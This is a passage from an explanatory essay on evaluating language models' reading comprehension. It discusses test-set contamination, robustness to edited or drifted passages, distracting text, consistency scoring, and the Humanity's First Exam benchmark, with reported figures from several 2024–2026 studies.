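Watching a model's scores during training may not reveal contamination either. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, trained it on paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. They mistakenly included the whole test set of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, because its publishers had labelled the file "train". They report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) that the model's GPQA score never made the sudden jump that would have alerted them.

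Contamination seems to be a growing problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that it worsened sharply within a month in late 2026 and affects even models that have only been pretrained.

### What can "out-of-distribution" mean now?

A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD has one obvious in-distribution test. Soofi S has at least 25, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company knows the number. Nobody can properly calculate a model's effective robustness without knowing which data are in-distribution for it.

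Researchers have begun to use tests that a model is unlikely to have seen, because the tests are newer than its training data, have been kept private, or have had their text altered. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests comprehension of research papers, separates its questions by date. It also rewrites questions and answers taken from published peer reviews so that a model cannot recall the original wording.

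None of these precautions is complete. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, and that even access-restricted ones can leak indirectly. Unseen items prevent a model from reciting answers, but they may not show how it handles a new kind of text or question. For example, a new SQuAD question about a new Wikipedia article would still be in-distribution for a model trained on SQuAD.

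The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes how three AI assistants did on the new papers from South Korea's 2027 university entrance exam, held in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and the free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English reading questions correctly when reporters gave them the papers. The free version of Perplexity answered 27 and left out one that required reading a chart. By contrast, D-Net, the MRQA winner, scored only 53.5 F1 on RACE's English exams in 2019, though it had to find the answers without seeing the options.

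This is strong evidence that current models can do such exams, but weak evidence about robustness. Even with 28 correct answers and no errors, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. The reporters did not control which tools each assistant used. Earlier years' exams are also likely to be in the training data, so the models had probably been trained on this type of exam, even though the questions were new.

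### Passages that real editors have changed

Altering a familiar passage is another way to test whether a model is reading it. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* alters passages using real Wikipedia edits and keeps the original reference answers. It tested 42 models, the most recent from late 2024. A large model's reply counted as correct if it contained a reference answer anywhere.

The researchers also built a harder set of 234 SQuAD questions by searching for edits that had made BERT-style models fail. The table compares scores on this set with the relative change across all the edited SQuAD passages.

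| Model | Hard set, original passages | Hard set, edited passages | Relative change, hard set | Relative change, all edited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 93.2 | 85.9 | −7.8% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.3 | 81.6 | −8.6% | −0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 73.9 | −15.6% | −0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 71.4 | −12.1% | −1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.2 | 73.1 | −13.2% | +0.4% |

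Ordinary edits had almost no effect on SQuAD scores. Scores fell sharply only on questions chosen because other models had failed them. Those drops show that newer models share some of the older models' weaknesses, but they don't establish that edits often cause errors.

Some of the hard questions may also be faulty. When people checked 210 similar failures from SQuAD 2.0, they could still find the right answer in only 86%. GPT-4o's drop of 7.3 points amounts to 17 of the 234 questions. If 14% of the hard set is faulty too, about 33 questions are affected, enough to account for the whole drop.

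The same kind of edit lowered scores more on other datasets, even without selecting for failures. Across 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, scores fell by an average of 3.9% on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA, 11% to 13% on the three parts of AdversarialQA, and 22.2% on DROP. AdversarialQA's passages come from SQuAD, so its larger drop probably has more to do with the questions than the passages. The DROP figure is harder to interpret because DROP's questions often require arithmetic, and an edit that corrects a number can change the right answer while leaving the old one somewhere in the passage. People checked only SQuAD items, so it is unclear how often this happened.

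### Passages that drift away from the training text

If a model partly relies on having read a passage before, it should do worse as the passage becomes less like the version it saw. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested this in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*. They used six datasets, including SQuAD and the part of AdversarialQA written against RoBERTa, and eight small models (about 1 billion to 13 billion parameters) whose training data are public.

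For each edited passage, a program searched the model's training data for Wikipedia text from the article with the same title and measured how close in meaning the best match was. The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by similarity and calculated the model's accuracy in each. They left out questions that the model could answer without the passage.

Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B answered 71.1% of the questions correctly in the most similar group and 12.5% in one of the least similar. The researchers also gave four of the datasets to people, whose accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the drifted passages had not simply become unreadable.

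A score of 12.5% is far below the roughly 50% that guessing would get on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, possibly because of how the researchers selected the questions. They removed every question that the model got right without the passage, which left only those on which its own guess was wrong. A model that ignored an unfamiliar passage and kept to its guess would therefore score close to zero. The result fits the idea that models fall back on memory when a passage looks unfamiliar, but it greatly overstates how often they would be wrong on ordinary yes-or-no questions.

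The decline was steep on SQuAD 2.0 and much shallower on HotpotQA, which requires combining two paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that answering SQuAD questions depends more on matching words, which editing disrupts.

These results seem to conflict with the tiny average changes on edited SQuAD passages. One possible explanation is that most edits leave a passage close to the version in the training data and only the rare heavy rewrites cause failures. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* counts against this, because it found almost no correlation between the number of characters an edit changed and whether BERT-style models failed. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was untouched in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of those where a model began to fail. Neither study tested drift on leading commercial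 models, because the method requires access to the training data.

### Irrelevant text and stable mistakes

Some recent tests of reasoning use distractions much like Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 language models graduate economics problems with and without a distracting detail that had no bearing on the answer. When the models answered without explaining themselves, the added detail lowered their average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%.

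The drop is about a fifth of the original score, so distracting text was still a problem for many models in 2026. But these problems test knowledge of economics as well as reading. The average also includes weak models, so it does not show how much the best ones lost. On the versions without a red herring, the best model answered 83% correctly and the worst 27%.

The researchers also asked every question five times and measured how often a model changed its answer. Their consistency index, which is 1 if the answer never changes, was 0.860 without the red herring and 0.867 with it. The models made many more mistakes with the red herring but were about as consistent, so a stable answer didn't mean that the red herring had failed to mislead the model.

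### Does robustness come with accuracy?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as this kind of consistency. It argues that robustness needs little separate attention, because models become robust on a task as they master it.

They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where a model judges whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA. BoolQ was the only reading-comprehension dataset. Each example appeared in 24 configurations, which combined:

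- two wordings of the prompt template
- two or four solved examples
- no noise, spaces replaced by another character, or random strings at both ends
- two settings for how much randomness the model uses in choosing words

A model is robust on an example only if all 24 outputs agree. Its robustness on a dataset is the share of examples where all 24 agree.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same output in all 24 configurations for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had been random, they would have done so for 33% to 54%. On BoolQ, where accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, robustness was on average 63 percentage points higher than random errors would produce. Errors are therefore concentrated on particular questions, and changing the prompt seldom turns a right answer into a wrong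 one.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in robustness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

A model can be consistent because it nearly always fails. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also examined results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that measures how much a model's score on each example varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4% but had the highest robustness of the 14 models listed, at 63%.

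A model can also be robust to rewording without being robust to new sources. The researchers changed the prompt template, the solved examples and the noise, but apparently kept the wording of BoolQ's passages and questions. Their results show that a model good at BoolQ will usually give the same answers when a user phrases the instructions differently, but not how well it would answer yes-or-no questions about legal contracts. BERT-Large scored 92.7 F1 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon reviews, and it could have lost those 12 points while giving the same answers to 24 versions of each prompt.

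Text from a new source changes what the model has to understand, so mastery of the old source is only partial evidence that the model will understand the new one. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not extend to strong adversarial attacks, changes in meaning or closed models. They suggest that older tasks which models have mastered may be ready for practical use. For reading comprehension, that seems justified only when users' passages and questions resemble those in the test.

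### Averaging or requiring every answer to be right

The 24 configurations test whether a model's answers agree, whether they are right or wrong. A stricter rule, which Gardner and colleagues used for contrast sets, gives credit only if every answer in a group of related items is right. An average gives partial credit instead. If a model answers each of k variants correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of getting all of them right is

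A = p^k

Five variants at 97% each give 0.97⁵, or 86%. The average for the same model is still 97%.

| Accuracy on each variant | 4 variants | 5 variants | 16 variants | 24 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 59% | 19% | 8% |
| 97% | 89% | 86% | 61% | 48% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% | 85% | 79% |

The stricter score depends heavily on the number of variants, so two such scores are comparable only if they use the same number. It also depends on how the errors are distributed. If the model with 97% accuracy fails all five variants of the same 3% of questions, its stricter score is also 97%. If its errors are spread out so that no question has more than one failed variant, the stricter score falls to 85%.

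The more useful score depends on the application. Someone who checks the answers may mainly care about the average number of errors. A program that asks the same kind of question thousands of times, with nobody checking the answers, needs a model that succeeds every time. A customer also should not get a different answer because of a small change in wording.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers applied the stricter rule to recent models in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants.

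To build a family, the researchers wrote a new question and gave it four times to each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. It also had to be simple to explain, easy to solve without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, each could solve every family. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the score for succeeding at least once and the score for succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

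The 85.8% matches the figure for five independent variants at 97% only by coincidence, because this test involves 16 answers, from four tries at each of four variants. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. Because they could solve every family at least once, their failures reflect unreliability more than a complete lack of ability.

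Every family began with a question that some model had answered incorrectly, so 85.8% is not an estimate of how reliably the best models handle everyday questions. As with AdversarialQA, the models used for selection and their close relatives may be at a disadvantage, though this bias is probably milder here because a single mistake by any of the five models was enough for a question to be selected. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes contamination of the rest less likely.

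Humanity's First Exam resembles the reading-comprehension tests more in method than in content. Like contrast sets, it groups similar items and requires a model to answer all of them correctly. Some of its questions contain a false premise, similar to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. But the researchers started from logical reasoning, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and false premises, rather than from questions about a passage. One example shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

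Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The low consistency score is therefore weak evidence of how reliably these models read a passage. But it shows that a model can average 97% and still fail on easy tasks. Scoring a reading-comprehension benchmark in the same way could show whether this also happens in reading.

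The test will also change as models improve. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which is another instance of adversarial data collection.
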